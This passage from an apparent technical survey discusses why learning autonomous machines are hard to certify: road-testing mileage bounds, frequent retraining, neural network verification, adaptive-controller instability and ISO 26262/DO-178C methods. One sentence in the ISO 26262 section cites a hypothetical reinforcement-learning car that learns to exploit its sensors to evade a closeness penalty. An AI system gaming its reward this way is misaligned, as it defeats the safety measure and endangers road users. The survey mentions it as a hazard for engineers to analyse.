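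Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even all this evidence together could not establish the failure rates required in aviation. The aircraft software guidance of the time set no numerical limit on software errors, which was in effect an admission of this. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its highest safety level, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognizes how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

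Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that it still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt was now about the simulator and the software that decides whether each answer is correct. They denied having set one numerical limit for all systems, because what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence.

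They also clarified that careful development and proof raise the probability that a program has no faults, in which case it will not fail however long it runs. This evidence does not show that a program fails once in a billion hours. The reasoning suits the airbag controller's short threshold rule, and may suit a simple programmed monitor that supervises a pedestrian detector, but it does not suit the detector itself, because its developers already know that it misses some pedestrians.

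### The same bound on the road

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the bound to cars. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous vehicle does no worse, a developer would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At that speed, the human rate is about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours. This target is about 270 times looser than aviation's, but a trial before release still could not show that a vehicle meets it.

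Testing for more common events takes far less driving. Showing that a driverless car matches the human rate of reported injuries takes 3.9 million miles without an injury, and showing that it matches the human rate of reported crashes takes 1.6 million miles without a crash. Crash records from driverless taxis can therefore be informative about injuries long before they are conclusive about deaths.

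A test without failures requires the fewest miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if a car is 20% safer than human drivers, its developer would need more than 11 billion miles of driving for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. That would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. The human death rate also changes over time, and had been 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

### A new version every month

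All these calculations assume that the car is the same at the end of the test as at the start. An operator with 1,000 taxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover 50 million miles a year, so a frozen version would reach 275 million in five and a half years. If the operator instead released a retrained version every month, the interval that Sifakis mentioned for Tesla, each version would drive only about 4.2 million miles. If every release reset the count to zero, a month without a death would show only that the rate is fewer than 72 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 66 times the human rate.

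| Time between releases | Miles per version | Lowest limit that a clean record supports (deaths per 100 million miles) | Taxis needed to reach the human rate before the next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.96 million | 312 | 286,000 |
| One month | 4.2 million | 72 | 66,000 |
| One year | 50 million | 6.0 | 5,500 |
| 5.5 years | 275 million | 1.09 | 1,000 |

A larger fleet gathers enough miles to measure the failure rate sooner, but a bad version also does harm faster. Over 275 million miles, a version as deadly as human drivers would kill about three people, and one ten times as deadly would kill about 30. A fleet of 66,000 taxis would drive those miles in a month, leaving the operator little time to notice a bad version and withdraw it. Tesla has far more cars than that, but where a driver supervises, the record reflects the car and the driver together.

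Injuries give quicker feedback. If a new version is released every month, each one drives just enough miles to show that its rate of reported injuries is no higher than the human rate, provided that it causes none. But taxis only as safe as human drivers would have about three reported injuries over that distance, so a version would need to be much safer than human drivers to have a good chance of a month without one.

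Five and a half years without a death is evidence about the average safety of the versions driven in that time. If 66 successive versions drive 275 million miles without a death, the operator can be 95% confident that their average rate was below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. But passengers ride in the newest version, and that average still allows it to be 66 times as dangerous as a human driver if the other 65 were flawless.

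Resetting to zero is the most pessimistic assumption, and whether it is reasonable depends on how similar the two versions are. Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of similarity between programs, and they warned that the damage from a bad fix has no upper limit. They saw merit in improving a product in small steps if its parts interact in simple, well-understood ways. But even in conventional software, fixes to some large systems eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Retraining a network is not a small step in this sense, and researchers have measured some retrained models getting worse at things their predecessors did well.

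A long run of improvement does not establish that the newest version is safe. Growth models use past improvement to forecast reliability. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted them to 51 months of Waymo's records of human drivers taking over, a period in which Waymo kept updating the software. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) recommended such forecasts for planning but argued against basing safety decisions on them. Most growth models assume that every fix succeeds or average out the setbacks, so their forecasts may not show that a particular update made the vehicle less safe, which someone about to ride in it needs to know.

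### Carrying evidence forward

The main proposal in the 2020 paper is conservative Bayesian inference. In Bayesian statistics, engineers start with a belief about how likely each possible failure rate is and revise it as results come in. When there are few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the starting belief, which nobody can justify in full detail. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask engineers for only a partial belief, such as "we are 90% sure that the car meets its design goal", and calculate the result for the least favourable full belief consistent with it.

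Let *p* be the rate that the developer has to demonstrate, *ε* the lower rate that the engineers aimed for, *θ* their prior confidence of having achieved it, and *c* the confidence required at the end. For a clean record, the least favourable belief puts the car either exactly at *ε* or barely above *p*, where a bad car is hardest to detect. The number of failure-free miles required is then approximately:

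*n* = ln[*c*(1 − *θ*) / ((1 − *c*)*θ*)] / (*p* − *ε*)

Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that their car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The formula gives 69 million miles instead of 275 million. (The two "95%" figures differ in meaning. The classical one says that a bad car would pass the test at most one time in twenty, and the Bayesian one says that this car is good with a probability of 95%.)

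The saving is too small to allow monthly releases. The 1,000 taxis would need nearly 17 months to drive 69 million miles. For the 4.2 million miles they drive in a month to be enough, the engineers would have to be 94.8% sure before the version carried any passengers, and the month of driving would add only the last 0.2 percentage points. Nearly all the confidence would have to come from simulation, checks on the programmed safety monitors, and the record of similar systems. Zhao and colleagues suggest all of these sources, but after a release the engineers must show that each one still applies.

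Developers can also claim less at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work in aviation. Flight tests might cover 1,000 flights before certification, whereas the Airbus A320 series had already made over 62 million. An authority could not get evidence in advance for a lifetime of flights, so it asks for enough confidence to cover perhaps the first six months of a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, they become evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet.

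Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini developed this idea for autonomous vehicles in 2022. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), an operator using their method expands in stages and at each stage conservatively estimates the chance of getting through a limited future period without failure.

A calculation shows why the stages should be short. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a design has no dangerous faults. Before any driving, the chance of a failure could be as high as 10%. After a period of driving without a failure, the chance of one in a further period of the same length is at most 2.6%, whatever the failure rate of a faulty design. A fault that often causes failures would probably have caused one already, and a fault that rarely does probably won't cause one in the next period. If the next stage is ten times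 as long as the failure-free period, the limit rises to 7.3%. These limits hold only while the design and its surroundings stay the same. If a release may have introduced a new fault, the chance of failure could be back at 10% or higher.

Later work tries to reuse part of the operating record after a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has driven through a winter and will now drive through the summer in the same city. The engineers state how sure they are that the new conditions are no worse than the old. In the example they are 90% sure, because difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. On that assumption, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The figure of 120 comes from a single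 numerical example, and the paper omits the proof.

In that example only the season changes, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates within this framework to future work. Earlier studies did address changed vehicles, but they assumed that the change was an improvement. That assumption is harder to support than a comparison of seasons, because there are records of how often it rains in July but none of how often a retrained detector will miss a cyclist the old one would have seen.

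Suppose, generously, that years of driving had shown the old version to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and that engineers were 90% sure the new one was no worse. The earlier calculation began with the same belief, so the new version would still need 69 million miles of its own. Uncertainty also accumulates over successive releases. If engineers are 99% sure each month that the new version is no worse, and these judgements are independent, the probability that none of a year's twelve releases made the taxi more dangerous is 89%.

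### Learning with no release

A taxi that learns in service has no release at which engineers could compare an old version with a new one, and it doesn't stay the same long enough to build up a record. If each taxi learns from its own trips, 1,000 taxis gradually become 1,000 different systems, and the operator can't simply add their miles together. Even if one taxi stopped learning, it would need 5,500 years to reach 275 million miles at 50,000 miles a year.

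Butler and Finelli noted in 1993 that a changing failure rate takes even more testing than a constant one, because testers have to estimate it separately for each point in time. They had already found the testing impractical for a constant rate.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that engineers might still treat the failure rate as constant if a simple safety subsystem that does not learn keeps the whole car's rate low. Changes in the learned parts may then matter little, and engineers can concentrate on showing that the subsystem is sound. But Zhao and colleagues call this only a first approximation, because changes in the learned parts also change the failures that the subsystem has to catch. For example, an emergency brake that stops the taxi short of obstacles offers no protection if the taxi learns to stop abruptly in front of a lorry.

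## What can be proved about networks, adaptive controllers and groups of machines

A mathematical proof covers every case in a stated range at once, which no trial fleet can do. If engineers can prove that a controller brakes for every combination of speed and distance in that range, they do not have to wait for rare failures to appear. They can rerun the proof on a retrained version, perhaps overnight, instead of driving another 275 million miles.

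*Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the task as *E*, *M* ⊨ *P*, meaning that a model *M* of the machine has the property *P* in the environment *E*. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists the same three elements and adds that software must be able to find the answer efficiently. The analysts of TRW's airbag controller had everything they needed, since their requirements were numbers and a computer could search their whole model.

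With a learning autonomous machine, engineers may not know how to write *P*, or *E* may leave out something important. The search may take too long to be practical, and for some groups of machines no search procedure can work in every case.

### Why the cases multiply

Most of the networks that verification tools handle are built from ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU is an artificial neuron that passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, explain their method on a network with two of them. The first neuron computes max(0, *x*) from the input *x*, the second computes max(0, −*x*), and the output is the sum. Each neuron is either active or inactive, which gives four cases:

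| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | *x* above 0 | *x* |
| Inactive | Active | *x* below 0 | −*x* |
| Active | Active | Only *x* = 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | Only *x* = 0 | 0 |

Within each case the network is a linear formula, which standard software can check quickly. To prove that the output never exceeds 1 when *x* lies between −1 and 1, a verifier can check each of the four cases. But each additional neuron doubles the number of cases, and 300 neurons give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

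Reluplex, the tool that Katz and colleagues built, avoids checking most of these cases. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, for example, the second neuron can never become active, which eliminates half the cases. The tool also guesses values for all the neurons and repairs the inconsistent ones, and it splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. In practice, splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

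No such shortcut is likely to work for every network. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete by translating a puzzle called 3-SAT into networks. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false meets every condition in a list, where each condition has a form such as "A or B or not C". A ReLU can represent one condition. If *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ are each 1 when the corresponding part of the condition is true and 0 when it is false, then 1 − max(0, 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃)) equals 1 when the condition is met and 0 when it is not. These outputs add up to the number of conditions only if all the conditions are met. A method that was fast for every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, along with thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

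NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the networks that Katz and colleagues wanted to check were easier than that. ACAS Xu is the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers were considering replacing a table of recommended manoeuvres, which took up more than 2 gigabytes, with 45 networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Testers had run 1.5 million simulated encounters with the system, but these could not rule out bad advice in situations between the simulated ones.

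For 42 of the networks, Katz and colleagues proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, within set ranges of distance and speed. The proof took about eight hours of computing for one version of the property and three and a half for another. A property about distant, slower aircraft took about 110 hours, and the tool timed out on 4 of 45 networks. The tool also found an input for which one network's advice differed from the original table's. The developers planned to fix this by retraining.

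The proofs also exposed a mistake in the requirements. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice for a distant, slower aircraft. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may keep recommending a turn after the danger has passed. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable, so the engineers had to correct the specification but not the networks.

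### The scale that verifiers reach in 2026

Researchers compare their tools every year on shared problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the latest round, presented in Lisbon in July 2026. The table gives the number of problems that the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled by proving the property or finding a counterexample.

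| Network | Size | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters | The ten properties from 2017 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | Same label after small changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | Pictures of 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still marks the object | 66 of 72 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Same label if no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 of its range | 123 of 200 |
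| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Same label after changes of 1 to 15 in each pixel value | 36 of 45 |

ACAS Xu problems that once took days, or never finished, now have a limit of 116 seconds each, and three tools solved them all. The competition also included 100 3-SAT problems translated into networks, and the winner solved every one. NP-completeness is therefore a poor guide to how long a particular network will take to verify.

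The number of parameters is also a weaker guide than one might expect to how hard a network is to verify. The winner did better on a classifier with 138 million parameters than on transformers with under 80,000. One reason is that transformers contain operations more complicated than a ReLU. Another is the size of the region that the proof must cover, since a small change to a picture leaves most neurons firmly active or inactive. Katz and colleagues had already seen the effect of region size in a single ACAS Xu network. Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the advice stayed the same within a distance of 0.01 from one input, and four hours for a distance of 0.1.

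Makers of driverless taxis rarely publish the sizes of their networks, but published designs suggest how much larger they are than the networks in the competition. The standard YOLOv2 detector normally takes images of 416 × 416 pixels, 64 times as many pixels as the competition version, which also replaces the main part of the network with a much smaller one. The base model of the original vision transformer has about 86 million parameters and 12 layers, while the competition's transformers have two or three layers. Developers are now adding vision-language models, often with billions of parameters, to physical machines. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, would verify the parts around such a model for which engineers can state precise requirements, but do not expect to prove the model as a whole correct.

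The verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the judges counted as incorrect, and one of them gave 955. The winner gave one, and the runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, gave none. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the proposers of that problem set had warned that the set is poor at catching false proofs, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The organizers hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that someone else can check.

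Even a correct proof may assume slightly different arithmetic from the car's, because computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the chip and the order of the operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) concludes that every verifier its researchers know of can miss outputs that the deployed network produces. It suggests making the proof follow the exact rounding rules of the deployed machine, which resembles the old practice of keeping the same processor in an aircraft for decades.

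### Why a robust detector may still miss pedestrians

Most image problems in the competition concern local robustness. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input *x* if it gives the same label to *x* and to every input whose coordinates each differ from those of *x* by at most δ. For a photograph, the coordinates are the pixel values.

This definition does not require the label to be right. A network that outputs "road" for every image is perfectly robust around every photograph. Engineers can begin with a photograph that the network labels correctly, but the proof covers only that photograph and its near copies. If the pedestrian takes one step to the left, many pixels change by far more than 1/255, and the proof no longer applies.

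The regions in these proofs are tiny. In one set of problems in the competition, a robot's camera shifts by about a hundredth of a millimetre. The transformers work on pictures of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values. A proof around one picture covers at most three values of each number, and covering all possible pictures would take more than 10⁵⁹⁰⁰ proofs. Nearly all of those pictures are noise that no camera will ever record, but to leave them out, engineers would need a mathematical description of the pictures a camera could record on a street.

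Training a network to be provably robust over larger regions also makes it less accurate. When its developers trained one design in the competition for changes of up to 2/255, it labelled 83.5% of its test pictures correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0% were both correct and robust. When they trained the same design for changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. In the traffic-sign problems, the winner found counterexamples in 36 of 45 cases, and no tool proved robustness in any of the other nine.

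A proof about pedestrians would also need a specification of what counts as a pedestrian, which Seshia and colleagues suspect may be impossible to write. *VERIFAI* (2019), which describes a toolkit for analysing such systems, makes the same point. ACAS Xu avoids the difficulty because its inputs are already distances, angles and speeds, and because its designers had a table to check its outputs against.

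Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the whole vehicle instead. Engineers can easily state, without mentioning pixels, that a car must keep a minimum distance from every object. Zheng and colleagues also want requirements about objects and their positions, and argue that a proof about a component has practical value only when engineers connect it to what the whole system must do.

This moves much of the difficulty into the model of the environment. To be safe, designers of conventional systems often model an environment that can do more than the real one. But if a model of a street allows a child to run out just ahead of any car, every car that travels at normal speed will fail verification, and if the model leaves such children out, a car that hits one may pass. Seshia and colleagues suggest stating the assumptions under which the proof holds and having the car check them as it drives,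 so a runtime monitor becomes part of the argument.

A set of problems in the competition shows another way to link pixels to objects. Its proposers trained one network to generate pictures of a car at a chosen distance ahead, with four more numbers to vary the surroundings, and joined it to another that estimates the distance from the picture. A verifier can then check whether the estimate is close to the true distance for every picture the generator can produce from a given range of inputs. The winner proved this in 8 of 21 cases and refuted it in 12. This property is much closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, but the pictures measure at most 64 × 64 pixels, and nobody has proved that the generator covers everything a real camera might see.

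### Controllers that adapt in service

All of these networks are frozen. If a machine learns in service, a proof about its network does not cover later versions of it. Seshia and colleagues say that verifiers must then either allow for future changes or repeat their work as the system learns. Control engineers took the first approach long before neural networks were common by proving properties of the rule that changes the controller.

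Engineers' main tool is a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from where it should be, much like the energy of a swinging pendulum. If they can prove that this quantity never increases, the system's error cannot grow without limit. An adaptive controller needs a function that covers both the error in the machine's motion and the error in the controller's settings.

Take a machine whose output *y* responds to a command *u* according to d*y*/d*t* = −*y* + 2*u*. The designers want it to follow an instruction *r* as smoothly as an ideal machine would, with d*y*ₘ/d*t* = −3*y*ₘ + 3*r*. They use the controller *u* = *mr* − *ky*. The right settings are *k* = 1 and *m* = 1.5, but the designers do not know the numbers in the first equation, so the controller has to find these settings itself. It measures the error *e* = *y* − *y*ₘ and adjusts its settings at a speed γ:

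d*k*/d*t* = γ*ey* and d*m*/d*t* = −γ*er*

The Lyapunov function adds the squared errors:

*V* = *e*²/2 + [(*k* − 1)² + (*m* − 1.5)²]/γ

In the derivative of *V*, the terms with the unknown settings cancel, leaving d*V*/d*t* = −3*e*², so *V* never increases. The settings stay within limits, and for any bounded instruction the error tends to zero, although the settings may not reach their ideal values. The proof holds for every starting point and doesn't require knowing the machine's parameters.

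The proof assumes that engineers know the form of the equation. They must know that a positive command pushes the output up, that the machine has no further dynamics, that its parameters stay constant and that nothing disturbs the measurement. Versions of the theorem for more complicated machines make similar assumptions.

Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein (1985) tested these assumptions in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. They used the machine above but added a lag between the command and its effect, like that of a real actuator. The lag settles in about a quarter of a second, while the machine itself takes about four seconds, so an engineer could reasonably leave the lag out of the model. In their simulations, the adaptive controller became unstable.

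This happens because the lag limits *k*. Without the lag, the machine is stable for any positive *k*. With the chosen lag, 229/(*s*² + 30*s* + 229) in control engineers' notation, a standard stability test gives a limit of about 17. Above that, the machine swings back and forth about two and a half times a second, and the swings grow. A fixed controller with *k* = 1 would be far below the limit, but the adaptive rule can raise *k* until it reaches the limit.

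A little sensor noise is enough to push *k* upwards. If the instruction is zero, the ideal output is also zero and *e* equals *y*. The rule then becomes d*k*/d*t* = γ*y*², which can never be negative, so any lasting ripple in the measurement makes *k* rise. With γ = 1 and a fast ripple of amplitude 0.1, *k* rises by about 0.005 per second and takes about 53 minutes to get from 1 to 17, so a short test would show nothing wrong. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that disturbances at any frequency, or instructions that oscillate at particular frequencies, could cause this kind of drift, and that engineers could not use the published algorithms with confidence. An adaptive flight controller had already played a part in the loss of an X-15 rocket plane in 1967.

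Other control theorists thought this too pessimistic. Karl Johan Åström, who analysed an early version of the examples in 1983, put much of the blame on instructions that gave the controller too little information about the machine at the speeds where the simple model was accurate. Theorists also developed several repairs. With a dead zone, the controller stops adapting when the error is small enough to be noise. With projection, it keeps each setting inside a range that the designers choose in advance, much as a car engine keeps its learned fuel correction within limits. With leakage, which Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotović proposed in the 1980s, the settings continually drift back towards zero:

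d*k*/d*t* = γ(*ey* − σ*k*)

With σ = 0.01, the ripple of amplitude 0.1 pushes *k* only to 0.5. But a ripple of amplitude 1 has 100 times the effect and would push *k* towards 50, far beyond the limit. Leakage also pulls the settings away from their best values when there is no noise, so a small error remains. Each repair restores a guarantee only if the designers also know, for example, the largest disturbance or the range of safe settings. Designers can often measure these values for an actuator.

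For neural networks, the strongest results are for controllers that had finished learning before the proof. One set of problems in the 2026 competition pairs a neural controller for a drone that moves in a vertical plane with a Lyapunov function that is also a network. The combined network has 275 parameters. The winner proved the stability condition in 68 regions of the drone's possible states and found violations in 12. Another set contains networks meant to certify that a controlled machine with two to six state variables will never leave a safe region. The winner proved six of these certificates correct and refuted the other six. Zheng and colleagues also cite a proof that covers an emergency braking controller, trained by reinforcement learning, together with a model of the car.

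The drone problems carry the same risk that Rohrs and colleagues exposed, because the drone in the proof is itself a small network trained to imitate the equations of flight. The proof doesn't cover anything that this network leaves out.

Extending the older argument to a detector that learns in service would be harder still. The terms in *V* cancel because the unknown settings multiply signals that the controller measures, which is not true of most parameters in a deep network. The controller also needs to measure its error continuously, but a taxi that fails to detect a pedestrian usually gets no signal that it has made a mistake.

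### An arbitrary number of machines

Verifying a group of machines can be difficult even if none of them learns. If each lorry in a convoy can be in 20 states, four lorries have 160,000 combinations and ten have about 10 trillion. Engineers can in principle check every combination because the number is finite, but they often want a single proof that covers a convoy of any length.

Apt and Kozen (1986) proved in *Limits for Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems* that no algorithm can always decide whether a property holds for groups of every size, even when each group has only finitely many states. Two years later, Ichiro Suzuki showed that this remains true when the members are identical and arranged in a ring.

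A group of machines can be made to behave like a computer. Suppose each machine in a row of identical machines stores one symbol and can pass a marker to its neighbour. The row can then imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, with each member acting as one square of the tape. A longer row gives the computer more memory. The property that no member ever signals that the program has finished holds for rows of every length only if the program runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program, so no procedure can decide the property for every group.

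Faster computers will not change this result, but it rules out only a method that works for all groups and all properties. Engineers can still prove things about a particular design. For example, they might show that a convoy of two lorries is safe and that adding one more lorry to a safe convoy keeps it safe.

There are also restricted kinds of group for which an algorithm always works:

- **Anonymous crowds.** Steven German and Prasad Sistla showed in 1992 that the problem is decidable for identical finite-state members that have no individual identities and interact two at a time.
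- **Simple token rings.** Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi showed in 1995 that if the token carries no information, engineers can check many properties on a ring of two to five members and extend the result to rings of every size.
- **Broadcasts.** If any member can send a message to all the others at once, safety properties ("nothing bad ever happens") are decidable, but properties that require something good to happen eventually are not.
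- **Groups with a maximum size.** Engineers can check each size separately, if they can afford the search.

The last case covers much of what happens on roads. A regulator can limit convoys to ten lorries, and a deadlock at a four-way stop involves only the four cars at the front.

### Which barriers are permanent

Undecidability is the only one of these barriers certain to last, and it also affects machines that don't learn. Henzinger and others proved in the 1990s that no algorithm can always decide whether even a single machine that combines a program with continuous motion will reach a dangerous state. Engineers still verify such machines by simplifying the model or accepting a cautious approximation, which may reject a safe design but never approves an unsafe one.

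Searching large networks takes much less computation than it did in 2017. Because verification is NP-complete, no tool is likely to handle every network quickly, but developers can choose networks that are easier to verify, and the competition already includes some trained for this purpose. Nobody knows whether this approach will ever work for a full-size detector.

Without a specification, even an infinitely fast verifier would have nothing to check. Engineers may still be able to substitute a property they can specify, as they did when they replaced "recognizes cars" with "estimates the distance correctly in every generated picture". Progress on missing specifications depends on describing streets and people better, which the verification competition does not measure.

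The controller that Rohrs and colleagues tested had a specification and a valid proof, but it failed because the model omitted a quarter-second lag. Conventional engineers also risk omitting something important whenever they use a model. However, a fixed controller with *k* = 1 would have tolerated the lag, whereas the adaptive one kept changing its own setting until it no longer could.

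## Safety standards read clause by clause, and what engineers report

Like a network verifier, the auditor who decides whether a brake controller may go on sale needs a specification to check against. Safety standards set out the evidence the auditor expects. A developer who cannot produce that evidence for a pedestrian detector will fail the audit, even if the detector rarely misses anyone, unless the auditor accepts other evidence.

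Rueß concludes from his contrasts that current practice under DO-178C and ISO 26262 does not support certifying embodied systems. But neither standard has a clause banning learned components. The difficulty comes from many smaller instructions about how to write, inspect and test software, some of which fit a neural network much better than others.

### The software methods in ISO 26262

Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, has tables that grade methods at each ASIL as highly recommended, recommended, or no recommendation for or against. In the table on error handling, the only method highly recommended at ASIL C is graceful degradation, in which the system keeps a reduced service going after a fault. At ASIL D, running an independent copy in parallel is also highly recommended.

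Many of the standard's methods assume that a person wrote the program. One forbids reusing a variable name, because reuse confuses people who read the code. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) cites clause 8.4.5, under which engineers inspect the finished software, and clause 9.4.5, under which they measure structural coverage. An inspector can read the few lines of an airbag's threshold rule and notice a mistake, but would learn nothing from reading several million trained parameters.

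In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki counted how many methods have this problem. The 2011 edition of Part 6 lists 75 methods. They set aside the 41 that concern the architecture because they assumed programmers would still write the code that connects the parts. They then sorted the remaining 34, which apply to individual units, by whether each would work on a learned component.

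Some unit-level methods work unchanged, mostly because they do not depend on what is inside the unit, such as testing values at the edges of the permitted range. Fault injection also works, since engineers can break a network's connections or change its parameters at random. Other methods need adapting because, for example, colleagues cannot step through a network together as they would a program. About 40% of the unit-level methods do not apply at all.

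That is roughly 14 of the 75 methods. The researchers found that machine learning affected only two of the standard's ten parts, hazard analysis and software. By this count most of ISO 26262 still applies, but the highly recommended methods that work unchanged are mostly for the lower ASILs, so the standard is least useful where a failure would do the most harm. The second edition, published in 2018, extended the standard to lorries, buses and motorcycles but added no methods for learned components.

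The count also depends on keeping a programmed architecture. Some developers train a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. Such a network has no separate units with their own functions, and retraining it on slightly different data can rearrange any internal structure an analyst has found. The 2017 paper therefore advised against encouraging these end-to-end designs. Engineers interviewed for *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) report that the industry has since moved towards them.

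A simple count gives a rule about variable names as much weight as a test. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, used a weighted score instead. They list 83 methods, and the extra eight match the number of coding guidelines on their list. For each ASIL *a*, the score is:

S(*a*) = Σ *C*(*m*) *R*(*m*, *a*) / Σ *R*(*m*, *a*)

Both sums run over the methods *m* of one type. *R* is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one. *C* is 1 if the method still works when something is missing, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the averages over the four ASILs. Verification here means checking a design or program by reading or analysing it, and testing means running it.

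| What the engineers lack | Verification methods that still work | Testing methods that still work |
|---|---|---|
| A specification | 50% | 52% |
| A component whose workings people can interpret | 26% | 97% |

Engineers who build a pedestrian detector lack both, so they can use at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods. The weights behind these scores reflect how strongly the standard recommends each method. Nobody has shown that a method with twice the weight catches twice as many faults, so the scores do not measure danger.

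Writing partial specifications lets engineers recover a little of what they lose. The 2017 paper suggests that if no pedestrian is more than 9 feet tall, the system can discard any pedestrian detection above that height. This removes some false alarms, but it does not help when the detector misses a pedestrian.

### An error rate with nothing to compare it to

Part 6 assumes, as Salay and Czarnecki put it, that if developers work with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software faults will be acceptable. Engineers therefore calculate failure rates for hardware but not for software. This makes sense for a threshold rule, which is either right or wrong. Developers of a pedestrian detector can measure how many pedestrians it misses in a set of test images, but Part 6 sets no limit on misses.

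Car and lorry engineers at a series of Swedish workshops run by Borg and colleagues raised the possibility of treating a wrong classification as a hardware failure, so that the hardware limits would apply. If every wrong answer counted, there would be no hope of meeting the strictest limit. A detector that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour would allow one mistake in 3.6 trillion images.

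Most mistakes on a single image are harmless, since another image arrives a tenth of a second later. Engineers could therefore count only those runs of mistakes that are long enough to delay braking. But they could not calculate how often such runs occur by multiplying the error rates for single images, as they might for two circuits that fail independently, because a coat that hides a pedestrian in one image will probably hide her in the next.

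The standard's definition of a hazard causes another difficulty. ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctioning behaviour, but a detector that misses an unusual pedestrian may be working exactly as its developers trained it. The 2017 paper adds the case of a driver who stops watching the road because the steering assistance seems so capable. It also describes a hypothetical car that learns by reinforcement and is penalised for driving too close to others. The car might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they don't register how close it is. The researchers thought existing fault analysis could handle the sensor problem, because engineers can trace it to a badly designed reward. For the overconfident driver, they wanted a broader definition of hazard.

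### Following one requirement into the code

Aircraft software standards put more weight on tracing. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) states the principle behind DO-178: developers must trace every line of code to a requirement, and every requirement to code. A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose that an aircraft must warn its pilots when it is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not down. Programmers refine this high-level requirement into a low-level one that names the signals, and then write:

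`if (altitude < 500 && !gear_down) warning = 1; else warning = 0;`

A reviewer can point to the part of the requirement that each part of this line carries out. Testers write their tests from the requirement, not from the code:

| Test | Altitude | Landing gear | Expected warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 feet | Up | Yes |
| 2 | 600 feet | Up | No |
| 3 | 400 feet | Down | No |

A tool then records which parts of the code the tests have exercised. DO-178C has five software levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. Tests 1 and 2 meet both requirements. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This requires test 3, because only comparing it with test 1 shows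 the effect of the landing gear.

The coverage record can reveal behaviour that no requirement calls for. Suppose a programmer had left in a line that silences the warning during maintenance. None of the three tests would execute it, so the record would show it as uncovered. The engineers would then have to find a requirement that justifies the line, add one, or delete the line.

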